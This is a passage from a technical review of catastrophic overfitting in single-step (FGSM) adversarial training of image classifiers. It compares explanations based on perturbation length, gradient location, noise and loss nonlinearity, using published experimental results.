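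The bound is very loose at realistic budgets. For 3×3 colour patches and ε = 8/255, the exponential expression is about 0.72. Direct calculation under the same assumptions gives an alignment of about 0.99, because the noise switches off only about 1% of the active units.

The result explains why FGSM works early in training in this type of network, and the ResNet-18's initial value of 0.85 suggests that something similar holds in deep networks. The result does not predict when FGSM will stop working, because the proof relies on the weights being independent, and training destroys that independence. The collapsed four-filter network is far below the bound.

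### The length of a multi-step attack

Another sign of nonlinearity is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation that a multi-step attack produces. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, study an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956. At each step, the attack computes the FGSM corner for the gradient at the current point and moves a fraction τ of the way towards it:

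δ ← (1 − τ)δ + τ · ε · sign(∇ℓ(x + δ)).

The first step goes all the way to the FGSM corner, and each later step goes only part of the way to a corner. The final perturbation is therefore a weighted average of corners. If the gradient keeps its signs along the whole path, these corners are all the same and the perturbation has the maximum ℓ2 norm, ε√d. If a coordinate's sign differs between corners, averaging makes that coordinate of the perturbation smaller in magnitude.

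Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prove that the length divided by ε√d equals

√(1 − 2 Σ αₗαⱼ(1 − cos βₗⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of steps, αₗ is the weight of step l in the average, and βₗⱼ is the angle between the sign vectors at steps l and j. For two steps, with the second going halfway, this becomes √(1 − k/d), where k is the number of coordinates whose sign changes. If 10% of the signs change, the ratio is 0.95, and if 30% change, it is 0.84. They report that networks that had collapsed always had more than 30% sign changes between the two steps, while more robust networks could have as few as 10%.

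In their FGSM training run at ε = 8/255, the ratio dropped together with accuracy under PGD. The ratio stayed high throughout a run that trained on ten-step Frank-Wolfe attacks. It revealed the collapse even when computed from a two-step attack that fooled the network on only 16% of images. PGD perturbations do not provide the same signal, because a large PGD step pushes most coordinates past the edge of the ball and clipping then returns them to ±ε, however much the gradients differ between steps.

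The length ratio and gradient alignment miss different errors. The ratio depends only on signs, so it is 1 for the classifier with the straight score, even though that classifier's error is large. But the ratio uses the gradient at the FGSM corner, which gradient alignment does not. Under loss C, 89% of the gradient's signs have flipped by the time the attack reaches that corner, and the two-step ratio is 0.33.

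This result is compatible with the coordinate-zeroing experiment, where shorter perturbations had smaller errors, even though short perturbations here go with a badly nonlinear loss. In the zeroing experiment, the experimenter chooses the length and the loss stays the same, whereas the length of a Frank-Wolfe perturbation depends on the loss, because the perturbation shrinks when successive gradients point in different directions. For Loss C, halving the FGSM step cuts the error from 6.05 to 1.51, as the second-order formula predicts, and the curvature that causes these errors also shortens the Frank-Wolfe perturbation.

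### Training images whose loss falls under attack

The average error over all images can hide a few images on which FGSM has already failed. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, call a perturbed training image abnormal if the attack's gradient step lowered its loss instead of raising it. The linear approximation predicts that this step will raise the loss unless the gradient is zero, so the linearisation error on an abnormal example, such as the one Loss C produces, is larger than the whole predicted gain.

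Lin and colleagues counted abnormal examples while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at ε = 16/255. A few appeared before the collapse, and the loss around them was visibly less linear than around other images. Their number was 19 times higher in epoch 9, when the collapse began, than before it, and 66 times higher in epoch 10. Within epoch 9, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

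Abnormal examples also help explain why FGSM accuracy rose to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD classified only 80.6% of unperturbed images correctly. The attack therefore barely harms a network that scores 86.7% under FGSM.

Lin and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the loss further and so produces more of them. *SORA* (2026) similarly argues that a step that overshoots the peak of the loss yields weak or abnormal examples, and that training on them can distort the loss surface further. It adds that a loss that falls partway along the gradient direction requires high curvature there. The curvature need only be high relative to the gradient. If the loss at an FGSM corner is no higher than at the start, it follows from the definitions that the downward curvature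 must reach a magnitude of at least 2ε‖g‖₁/‖δ‖₂² somewhere along the way, which is very little if the gradient is tiny.

Leaving the abnormal examples out of training tests the circle. When Lin and colleagues did this, the collapse was delayed but still happened. Training on abnormal examples evidently speeds up the collapse, but something else can cause it. They also found abnormal examples in multi-step adversarial training, so having some is not enough to cause a collapse.

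Another of their experiments suggests that the shape of the network's output matters more than the direction in which the loss moves. When they penalised only the number of abnormal examples and the fall in those examples' loss, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%. It reached 23.9% when they added a third penalty, which applied if the logits of abnormal examples changed more under attack than those of normal ones.

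### Does nonlinearity cause the collapse?

The loss must be somewhat nonlinear when the collapse happens. FGSM misses the maximum loss in the ball by at most 2γ, so if PGD finds a much higher loss than FGSM does, γ must be at least half the difference. This agrees with the values of around 10 that Qin and colleagues measured for γ after training with one or two PGD steps. It is harder to tell whether the loss becomes nonlinear before the collapse, and what makes it do so.

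Pan retrained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and took measurements every 50 batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped only after that, over about 75 batches. The two drops seem simultaneous when measured once per epoch. If both perturbations were corners of the ball, the cosines would mean that their signs differed in about 10% of coordinates at first and 34% later. That is close to the range Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report for robust and collapsed networks.

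The approximation therefore deteriorates before most of the robustness is lost. This means the nonlinearity is not only an after-effect of that loss, although it could still be an early symptom of some other change. The order is less clear for individual images. About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. Images that the network had classified by the smallest margins tended to lose robustness first, and the order was similar in a second training run.

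Changing the training data can also cause the collapse. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) describes experiments that add patterns to CIFAR-10 images to help identify the class. With FGSM training at ε = 6/255, the curvature of the loss exploded only at an injection strength of 8/255, the one that caused a collapse. At a strength of 2/255, the network seemed to rely only on the original images' features. The curvature did not increase when the injected patterns were orthogonal to those features.

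In their explanation, the network's loss becomes more curved because this lets the network combine different features and so learn the training data better. On this account, the features in the data cause the collapse by making the loss nonlinear. The experiment shows that data can trigger both the explosion in curvature and the collapse, but it cannot separate their effects because the two still occur together.

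*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats catastrophic overfitting as the same kind of overfitting that occurs in a backdoor attack, where someone plants a pattern (the trigger) in the training data and the network learns to respond to it instead of the image's content. On this account, a network with catastrophic overfitting relies on patterns in the perturbations. This would explain its high accuracy under FGSM, since the perturbation would be helping it find the label. The account is compatible with the explanation based on nonlinearity. An FGSM perturbation can never lower a linear loss, so a network can benefit from one only if the linear approximation fails.

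### Pan's weight-drift account

Pan looks for the cause of the collapse in how the weights move during training. Pan's training procedure also keeps an exponential moving average of the weights, which changes more slowly than the current weights. In one 100-batch interval, the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout the collapse.

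Pan then evaluated networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training objective stayed within ±7.5% of its level along every line, but robustness fell by 69–77% on the lines that ended after the collapse. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct this drift.

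This is expected when the objective measures the loss only at the corner selected by the linear approximation. Once the approximation fails, the loss can rise elsewhere in the ball without raising the objective. But the objective may be less flat than ±7.5% suggests. Pan trains with label smoothing of 0.4, which gives the wrong classes part of the target probability. If that 0.4 is spread evenly over all ten classes, the loss cannot fall below 1.44, while assigning every class the same probability gives 2.30. A band of ±7.5% around a loss of 1.8 covers almost a third of that range. If the measured objective includes the smoothing, the network's fit to the FGSM examples could change noticeably while the objective stays within the band.

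The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops more than 8 percentage points below its best value. Pan applied this to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of the four that used them, which averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan notes that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

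Small changes in the timing of the reset can matter a lot. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the average had also begun to deteriorate, and final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave a final accuracy of 49.99%, which is good evidence that the benefit comes from returning to the average.

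The remedy works much less well for plain FGSM training, where it reached only 38.34%. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting persistently in one direction and pulling the average with them. Such a drift suggests that something is pushing the weights. This weakens the claim that training exerts no force in the direction of the collapse, because Pan measured the flat paths in plain FGSM training too. The push could come from a small but steady gain on the training objective from making the loss nonlinear, as we would expect from both the experiments with injected features and the comparison with backdoors.

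## Does a shorter perturbation explain why a random start helps FGSM training?

Starting FGSM from a random point in the ball delays the collapse of FGSM training and adds almost no computation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Later experiments avoided the collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

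### The random start and the diversity hypothesis

Wong and colleagues found the method by comparing FGSM training with "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass both to update the weights and to perturb the images. The two are very similar, yet free training withstood PGD and researchers did not believe that FGSM training could. One difference is that free training starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, while FGSM starts from the unperturbed image. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from either a leftover or a random perturbation, its robustness became comparable to that of free and PGD training, with the random start doing slightly better.

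Their method draws η uniformly from the ball, computes the gradient at x + η, takes a sign step of size α and clips the result:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η))).

"Fast is better than free" recommends a step size of α = 1.25ε and attributes the benefit of the random start to diversity. FGSM trains only on corners of the ball, while the random start produces perturbations throughout it. As evidence, the paper reports that catastrophic overfitting returned at ε = 8/255 with α = 2ε, which pushes every coordinate to ±ε. But this step size also makes the perturbation as long as FGSM's, so the result is equally consistent with the random start helping because it shortens the perturbation.

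Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the diversity hypothesis by modifying ten-step PGD training. After each attack, they moved the perturbation to a corner of the ball, so the network never trained on an interior point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, over five seeds, this gave 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. Training only on corners is evidently harmless when the attack uses several gradient steps to find them.

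Every corner has the maximum length, ε√d, so the same experiment shows that long perturbations do not cause the collapse by themselves. Length can matter only because a single-step attack relies on one linear approximation over the whole distance.

A multi-step attack might not need diversity even if a single-step attack does, so Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested the diversity hypothesis on single-step training. They started from a random corner instead of a random interior point and used a step of 1.5ε, so that after clipping each coordinate could only be ±0.5ε or ±ε. The best network reached 42.72% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.69% for the usual random start, so single-step training doesn't need to cover the interior of the ball either.

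The exact distribution of the starting points also seems to matter little. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) compares three kinds of random start, including one that sets every coordinate to ±ε/2, and their accuracies differ by at most about one percentage point. For two-step PGD training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no benefit from a random start. Accuracy was 48.43% without one and 48.07% with one, even after they doubled the step size to suit it.

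### How much shorter is the perturbation?

The length of a random-start perturbation follows from what happens to one coordinate. Suppose the gradient is positive there. The coordinate starts at a uniform random value η in [−ε, ε], moves up by α and stops at ε if it would go further. For α between 0 and 2ε, its mean square is

(1/2ε) · [∫ x² dx from α − ε to ε, plus αε²] = −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3.

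The integral covers the starting values that need no clipping, and the term αε² covers those that end at ε. A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. Adding up d coordinates and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square length,

√d · √(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3).

Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove this formula as a lemma and note that the average length cannot exceed it. In thousands of dimensions, the average length is almost equal to the formula's value. The length rises from 0.58ε√d at α = 0, where the perturbation is a uniform random point, to ε√d at α = 2ε, where it is always a corner. At the recommended α = 1.25ε, the length is 0.89ε√d. With ε = 8/255, a perturbation that changes every coordinate by about 7/255 has the same length.

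The derivation treats the noise in a coordinate as independent of the sign of the gradient there, which is only approximately true because the noise moves the point where the attack computes the gradient. If the sign always matched the noise, a step of 1.25ε would push every coordinate to ±ε, and the perturbation would be no shorter than FGSM's. But the noise in one of 3,072 coordinates normally has little effect on the gradient there, so the formula should be accurate for most networks.

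The reduction in length is modest. The second-order bound on the linearisation error depends on the squared length, which falls by 21%.

### FGSM with a smaller step

If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, then plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work just as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They tested every network at ε = 8/255 and used early stopping, which keeps a version of the network saved before the collapse.

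| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

The small difference between the last two rows is the best evidence for the length explanation. But because of early stopping, we can't tell whether training would have collapsed later. Training with a step of 7/255 is the same as FGSM training for a budget of 7/255, except for the budget at test time. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs without early stopping, FGSM training worked only up to 6/255, so the run with the shorter step would probably have collapsed too, at least with some seeds. The random start at 8/255 kept 45.10% without early stopping.

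Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli ran this comparison without early stopping, for 200 epochs instead of 30. Plain FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting with steps of 1/255 to 5/255, but its final accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 0.11% with a step of 6/255 and 0.03% with 7/255. Training with a random start and α = ε = 8/255 avoided catastrophic overfitting on the same schedule. By the lemma, its perturbations are as long as a plain FGSM step of 6.5/255, which is longer than the 6/255 step that failed.

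The shorter schedule gives a similar result. With α = 1.25ε, training with a random start worked up to ε = 9/255, where the perturbations are as long as those of plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Plain FGSM failed at 7/255. Besides shortening the perturbations, the random start evidently lets training tolerate longer ones than plain FGSM does.

Shortening the step helps in plain FGSM training, but the network then trains on a smaller ball than the one used at test time. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run with a step of 5/255 did not collapse, but its final accuracy was only 36.38%. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* also reports no collapse with a step of 4/255.

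### Which point is linearised?

The lemma measures the perturbation from the original image x, but the random-start attack computes its gradient at x + η, so its linear approximation predicts how the loss changes between x + η and the final point. The relevant distance is therefore the length of the clipped step, which the following calculation derives from the definitions.

If the gradient is positive, a coordinate moves up by α or by its remaining distance to ε, whichever is smaller. The remaining distance, ε − η, is uniform between 0 and 2ε. The mean square of the move is

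(1/2ε) · [∫ u² du from 0 to α, plus α²(2ε − α)] = α² − α³/(3ε),

and the root-mean-square length of the clipped step is √d · √(α² − α³/(3ε)). At α = 1.25ε it is 0.955ε√d. Measured from the point where the attack computes the gradient, the random start reduces the squared length by only 9%, less than half of the 21% that the lemma suggests.

A third measure is how far the step moves each coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign. This may matter more than length, because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. The average move is α − α²/(4ε), or 0.86ε at α = 1.25ε. It is the same from x as from x + η, because the noise averages to zero. The table compares the three measures. Its last two rows describe training methods without clipping, covered later in this section.

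| Training perturbation | Length from the image, in units of ε√d | Length from the gradient's location, in units of ε√d | Average move along the gradient's signs, in units of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, α = ε | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FGSM, α = 0.875ε | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Random start, α = ε | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Random start, α = 1.25ε | 0.89 | 0.955 | 0.86 |
| Random start, α = 2ε | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
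| Noise up to ε, α = ε, no clipping | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise up to 2ε, α = ε, no clipping | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The early-stopping experiment cannot distinguish between the first and third measures. At ε = 8/255, FGSM with the recommended random start moves each coordinate an average of 6.9/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign, so a plain step of 7/255 matches it in both length and average movement.

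The third measure also shows that if the loss were exactly linear, the random start with α = 1.25ε would achieve only 86% of FGSM's gain, because three eighths of the coordinates stop short of the best value the ball allows.

None of the three measures explains what happened when Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the noise from only one of the two places where it appears. In one variant, they computed the gradient at the original image but still added the sign step to the random start. With α = ε, this variant has exactly the same values as the ordinary random start on all three measures (0.82, 0.82 and 0.75), yet they report, without giving figures, that training failed. It also failed when they computed the gradient at the random point but added the step to the original image.

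They also gradually separated the point where the gradient is computed from the point where the step is added. They drew two random points, η₁ and η₂, added the sign step to η₁, and computed the gradient at the mixture (1 − t)η₁ + tη₂. At t = 0 this is the ordinary random start, and training did not collapse at ε = 8/255. Training collapsed earlier as t increased, even though the length of the perturbation does not depend on t.

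The distance from the point where the gradient is computed explains part of this. It follows from the definitions that, when α = ε, this distance is 0.82ε√d at both t = 0 and t = 0.5, and ε√d at t = 1, as for FGSM. Since the distance does not change between t = 0 and t = 0.5, it does not explain a steady trend.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used these runs to test another kind of diversity, the difference between two perturbations generated for the same image. Before the collapse, this difference was almost the same at every t, so it could not explain why the outcomes varied either.

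The gradient's location matters, possibly because a network can more easily learn to resist an attack that always computes the gradient at the training image. A small distortion of the loss around that image is enough to misdirect the attack. If the attack uses a new random location each time, the distortion has to extend over much more of the ball. No published experiment has tested this explanation directly.

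*SORA* (2026) proposes a measure called PertAlign that follows the attack's actual step. It is the cosine between the gradient at x + η and the gradient at the final perturbed point, whereas gradient alignment compares the gradients at x and x + η. For small steps, *SORA* proves that one minus PertAlign is approximately

(α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖²,

where h is the Hessian times the step direction, divided by the length of the gradient, and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to the gradient. For a given Hessian, the misalignment thus grows with the square of the step from x + η. The original image does not enter into it.

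### Stretching the perturbation to FGSM's length

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tested the length explanation by rescaling random-start perturbations to the same ℓ2 norm as FGSM's. If the random start helped only by shortening the perturbation, training should then have collapsed as it does with FGSM.

At ε = 8/255, training collapsed for α = ε but not for α = 0.25ε, 0.5ε or 0.75ε. At ε = 12/255, it did not collapse for the two smallest values of α. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its length, and that perturbations closer to the random start can be longer without causing a collapse.

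This refutes the claim that distance from the original image decides the outcome, but the result is less clear for distance from the point where the gradient was computed. Stretching starts from the image x, but the attack computed the gradient at x + η, so a perturbation close to η stays near that point even when its total length equals FGSM's. The table gives each distance as the size of a uniform per-coordinate change with the same length. The distances are calculated from the definitions, and the accuracies are those of the final networks under PGD.

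| Budget | Step α before stretching | From the image | From the gradient's location | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.25ε | 8/255 | 4.2/255 | 34.23% |
| 8/255 | 0.5ε | 8/255 | 5.6/255 | 36.36% |
| 8/255 | 0.75ε | 8/255 | 6.8/255 | 36.4% |
| 8/255 | ε | 8/255 | 7.7/255 | 10.09% |
| 12/255 | 0.25ε | 12/255 | 6.3/255 | 19.19% |
| 12/255 | 0.5ε | 12/255 | 8.3/255 | 18.96% |
| 12/255 | 0.75ε | 12/255 | 10.2/255 | 0.04% |
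| 12/255 | ε | 12/255 | 11.5/255 | 0% |

Within each budget, the runs that collapsed are those in which the final perturbed input was farthest from x + η, the point where the gradient was computed. This experiment therefore fits the length explanation reasonably well if length is measured from x + η. No single threshold works for both budgets, however, because training collapsed at a distance of 7.7/255 with the smaller budget but not at 8.3/255 with the larger one.

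Stretching also pushes coordinates outside the ball. At α = 0.25ε the factor is 1.66, so a coordinate can change by up to 1.66ε. The experiment therefore varies the maximum change per coordinate as well as the length.

Even when training with long perturbations doesn't collapse, the resulting network may not be very robust. At ε = 8/255, the best network during training reached 43.8% robust accuracy with α = 0.75ε but only 34.05% with α = 0.25ε, even though the perturbations were equally long. With α = 0.25ε, the perturbations are mostly noise, so the network trains on weaker adversarial examples.

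### Training without clipping

The strongest evidence against the length explanation comes from methods that omit the clipping. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used the ordinary random start with α = ε but did not clip the result back to the ball. This increases the perturbation's ℓ2 length from 0.82ε√d to 1.15ε√d when measured from the image, and from 0.82ε√d to ε√d when measured from the point where the gradient is computed. If the length explanation is right, either increase should make the linear approximation less accurate and cause training to collapse at a smaller ε.

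Instead, removing the clipping increased the largest radius at which training worked. On their schedule, plain FGSM worked up to 5/255, random-start FGSM with clipping up to 8/255, and random-start FGSM without clipping up to 11/255. At 8/255, the best networks had an average accuracy under PGD of 47.56% without clipping and 43.57% with it, over five seeds.

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, took this further with a method called N-FGSM. It adds uniform noise of up to 2ε per coordinate and then takes a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, with no clipping around the original. They regard the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image before the attack begins, and so see no reason to confine it to the attack's budget.

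"Make Some Noise" proves that adding noise of up to k in each coordinate and then taking an FGSM step of size α gives a perturbation with a root-mean-square ℓ2 length of √d · √(k²/3 + α²). N-FGSM uses k = 2ε and α = ε, so its length is 1.53ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this is 2.66, compared with 1.74 for FGSM. N-FGSM's perturbations extend outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, since a coordinate can change by up to 3ε and about half of the coordinates change by more than ε.

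The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD, averaged over three seeds. The test attacks stay inside the ball, and each network is tested at the same budget it was trained for.

| Training method | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clipped random start | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
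| PGD, ten steps | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

de Jorge and colleagues say explicitly that their results contradict the view that the random start is useful mainly because it reduces the ℓ2 norm. Measuring from x + η does not rescue that view. N-FGSM takes exactly the same step as FGSM from the point where it computes the gradient, with the same length and the same move along the gradient's signs. FGSM collapses at 8/255, and N-FGSM survives at twice that budget.

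Another of their experiments separates the step from the noise at ε = 8/255. All the lengths follow from their formula.

| Noise up to | Step α | Length from the image, in units of ε√d | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | ε | 1.04 | 47.93% |
| 0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.28 | 0.0% |
| ε | 1.25ε | 1.38 | 49.68% |
| 2ε | 1.25ε | 1.70 | 49.77% |

The last three rows differ only in the amount of noise. They use the same step, so the distance from the point where the gradient is computed is 1.25ε√d in each. Only the shortest of the three perturbations causes the collapse. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives almost the same accuracies, including the collapse in the second row.

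The step size matters even when the noise stays the same. With noise of up to 0.5ε, increasing the step from ε to 1.25ε destroys the network's robustness. With noise of up to ε, increasing it from 1.25ε to 1.5ε does the same. De Jorge and colleagues found that reducing the step worked better than increasing the noise when N-FGSM needed adjustment for a wider network on SVHN at budgets of 10/255 and 12/255.

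Clipping helps explain why earlier methods did not benefit from more noise. If a method adds noise of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and then clips to the ball, the average move along the gradient's signs is only 0.5ε, compared with 0.75ε for noise of up to ε and 1.0ε without clipping. These values follow from the definitions and agree with de Jorge and colleagues' finding that clipping makes the perturbations more like pure noise, and that the resulting loss of robustness increases with the amount of noise.

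### Other datasets and architectures

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, FGSM training did not fail on ImageNet at 4/255, even though the perturbations were longer than on CIFAR-10. This only rules out a single limit on length for all datasets, because the curvature of the loss can differ between them.

The results at 6/255 are more surprising, because there the two training methods use the same dataset and architecture. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM did not, even though plain FGSM's perturbations were longer. Later, de Jorge and colleagues found the opposite.

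| ImageNet, ε = 6/255 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.6% | 0.08% |
| Random start | 0.1% | 16.49% |

Both groups based their training on the same published procedure, but de Jorge and colleagues left out its changes of image resolution. Neither group reports the variation between seeds for ImageNet, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion say that repeating the runs would have taken too much computation. With one result for the length explanation and one against it, the ImageNet experiments are weak evidence either way. N-FGSM's 17.12% at this budget adds little evidence, because de Jorge and colleagues used a step of only 4/255 for it.

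The comparisons between small datasets are more reliable. SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have the same number of coordinates, so the perturbations have the same length at the same budget. At 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's random-start training gave 45.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% on SVHN, over five seeds each.

The perturbation length that single-step training can tolerate depends on the network as well as the data. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, FGSM training at 8/255 gave a ResNet-18 no robustness, while a VGG-16 reached 44.0% robust accuracy and collapsed only at 10/255.

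### How noise could compensate for length

Results from the unclipped methods contradict the claim that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. They are compatible with the broader claim that FGSM training works as long as the linear approximation is accurate, because noise may allow a longer step by making the network's loss less curved.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the loss around an image is quadratic with Hessian H, and training adds uniform noise between −k and k to each coordinate. The noise raises the average loss by (k²/6) · tr(H). Training therefore penalises the trace of the Hessian, and doubling k quadruples the penalty. de Jorge and colleagues make a similar argument, citing earlier theory that connects noise with smoother functions.

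The penalty is imperfect because it encourages a low trace, which a network can also achieve through strong downward curvature in some directions, without making the loss any more linear. Noise alone is not enough either, since de Jorge and colleagues found that training only on noisy images improved robustness at small budgets but had little effect at larger ones.

They also plotted the loss around a test image at the end of training. It was close to linear for N-FGSM and highly nonlinear for FGSM and the clipped random start, both of which had collapsed. This supports the connection between linearity and avoiding collapse, but it does not show that the noise caused the linearity, because any network that has avoided collapse should have a smoother loss than one that has collapsed. A better test would compare the curvature of networks trained with different amounts of noise before any of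 them collapses.

*SORA* offers a different explanation, which revives part of the diversity hypothesis. It attributes the collapse to perturbations that are large and always the same size, because the network can then lower its loss at the points those perturbations reach without lowering it elsewhere. After training at 8/255 collapsed, *SORA* tested the network with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. On this view, training should vary the step size, and random starts help because they add some variation.

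De Jorge and colleagues tested a simple method that fits this explanation. They multiplied each coordinate of a clipped random-start perturbation by a separate random number between 0 and 1, and training did not fail at any budget they tried. But this also reduces the root-mean-square length to 58% of its previous value, so the length explanation predicts the same result. N-FGSM is harder to explain by varying step sizes, because its step from the noisy image always has size ε in every coordinate, although the step's start and end points vary.

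The length explanation therefore holds in a limited form. For a given network, dataset, training schedule and amount of noise, FGSM training collapses if the step is long enough, and a shorter step can prevent the collapse. The random start shortens the perturbation, but it also moves the point where the attack computes the gradient. The variant that kept the noise in the perturbation but computed the gradient at the original image failed at the same length, so moving that point must account for at least part of the benefit.

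## What can be done when the linear approximation is poor?

A training method can change the perturbation so that it does not rely on the linear approximation over a long distance, or it can add a penalty that makes the loss closer to linear. A few recent methods also use the second-order term.

### Shorter steps where the gradient is large

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) give every training image its own step size. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM and sorted the training images by their average gradient length. They then trained new networks only on the images with the longest gradients or only on those with the shortest. With ε = 8/255 and a step of 10/255, none of these networks collapsed. As the step increased, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapsed first.

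Their method, ATAS, sets the step for each image to

α = α_max / (1 + √v/c),

where v is a running average of the squared ℓ2 norm of the image's gradient, α_max is 16/255 and c is 0.01 for CIFAR-10. An image with a gradient of length 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one with a gradient of length 0.03 gets 4/255. Each attack starts from the perturbation left over from the previous epoch.

The rule needs no extra gradients, so training takes about as long as with a fixed step. It uses more memory, because the method stores a perturbation for every training image. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues shrink the stored perturbations from 224×224 to 32×32 pixels. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with the adaptive step reached 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.5% for the same method with a fixed step.

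They also tried the rule with an ordinary random start on a WideResNet-28-10. Training did not collapse, even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the fixed 8/255 in the version they compared it with. Which images get the long steps seems to matter more than the average step length.

The two-class formulas from earlier explain part of this. Inside one linear piece, the second-order error of an FGSM step α, divided by the gain that the linear approximation predicts, is ½pα‖∇m‖₁, where m is the margin and p the probability of the correct class. The step should therefore be shorter where the margin is steeper, and the rule does shorten it there. But the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇m‖₂, which also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. So the rule takes the longest steps on images that the network classifies confidently, although for a given margin gradient their relative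 error is the largest. Huang and colleagues' proof that the adaptive step speeds up convergence doesn't resolve this problem, because it assumes that the loss is concave in the image, and cross-entropy is convex inside a linear piece.

### The ℓp step

FGSM moves a coordinate by the full ε even if the gradient there is almost zero. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, replace the sign with a smoother function:

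δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

where the absolute value, power and product apply to each coordinate separately. (Here p is the order of a norm, not a probability.) This δ maximises ⟨g, δ⟩ among all perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most ε. At p = 2 it is a step of length ε along the gradient, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. No coordinate ever changes by more than ε, so the perturbation stays inside the ℓ∞ ball.

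If a perturbation of a d-dimensional input has ℓp norm at most ε, with p ≥ 2, its ℓ2 norm is at most ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, this limit is 1.74 for FGSM (p = ∞), 1.35 for p = 32, 0.64 for p = 8 and 0.03 for p = 2.

No single value of p worked well in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments. Training eventually collapsed on CIFAR-10 when p was 32 or more, and on CIFAR-100 when p was only 16. Training was stable when p was 2 or 4, but accuracy under PGD was only 20–40%. They therefore choose p separately for each image, based on how concentrated its gradient is.

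They measure concentration with PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², the participation ratio defined earlier. They also plot the original quantity from quantum mechanics, (Σgᵢ²)²/Σgᵢ⁴, under the name PR. The two are not interchangeable, since for a gradient with Gaussian entries PR₁ is about 64% of d and PR is about 33% of d.

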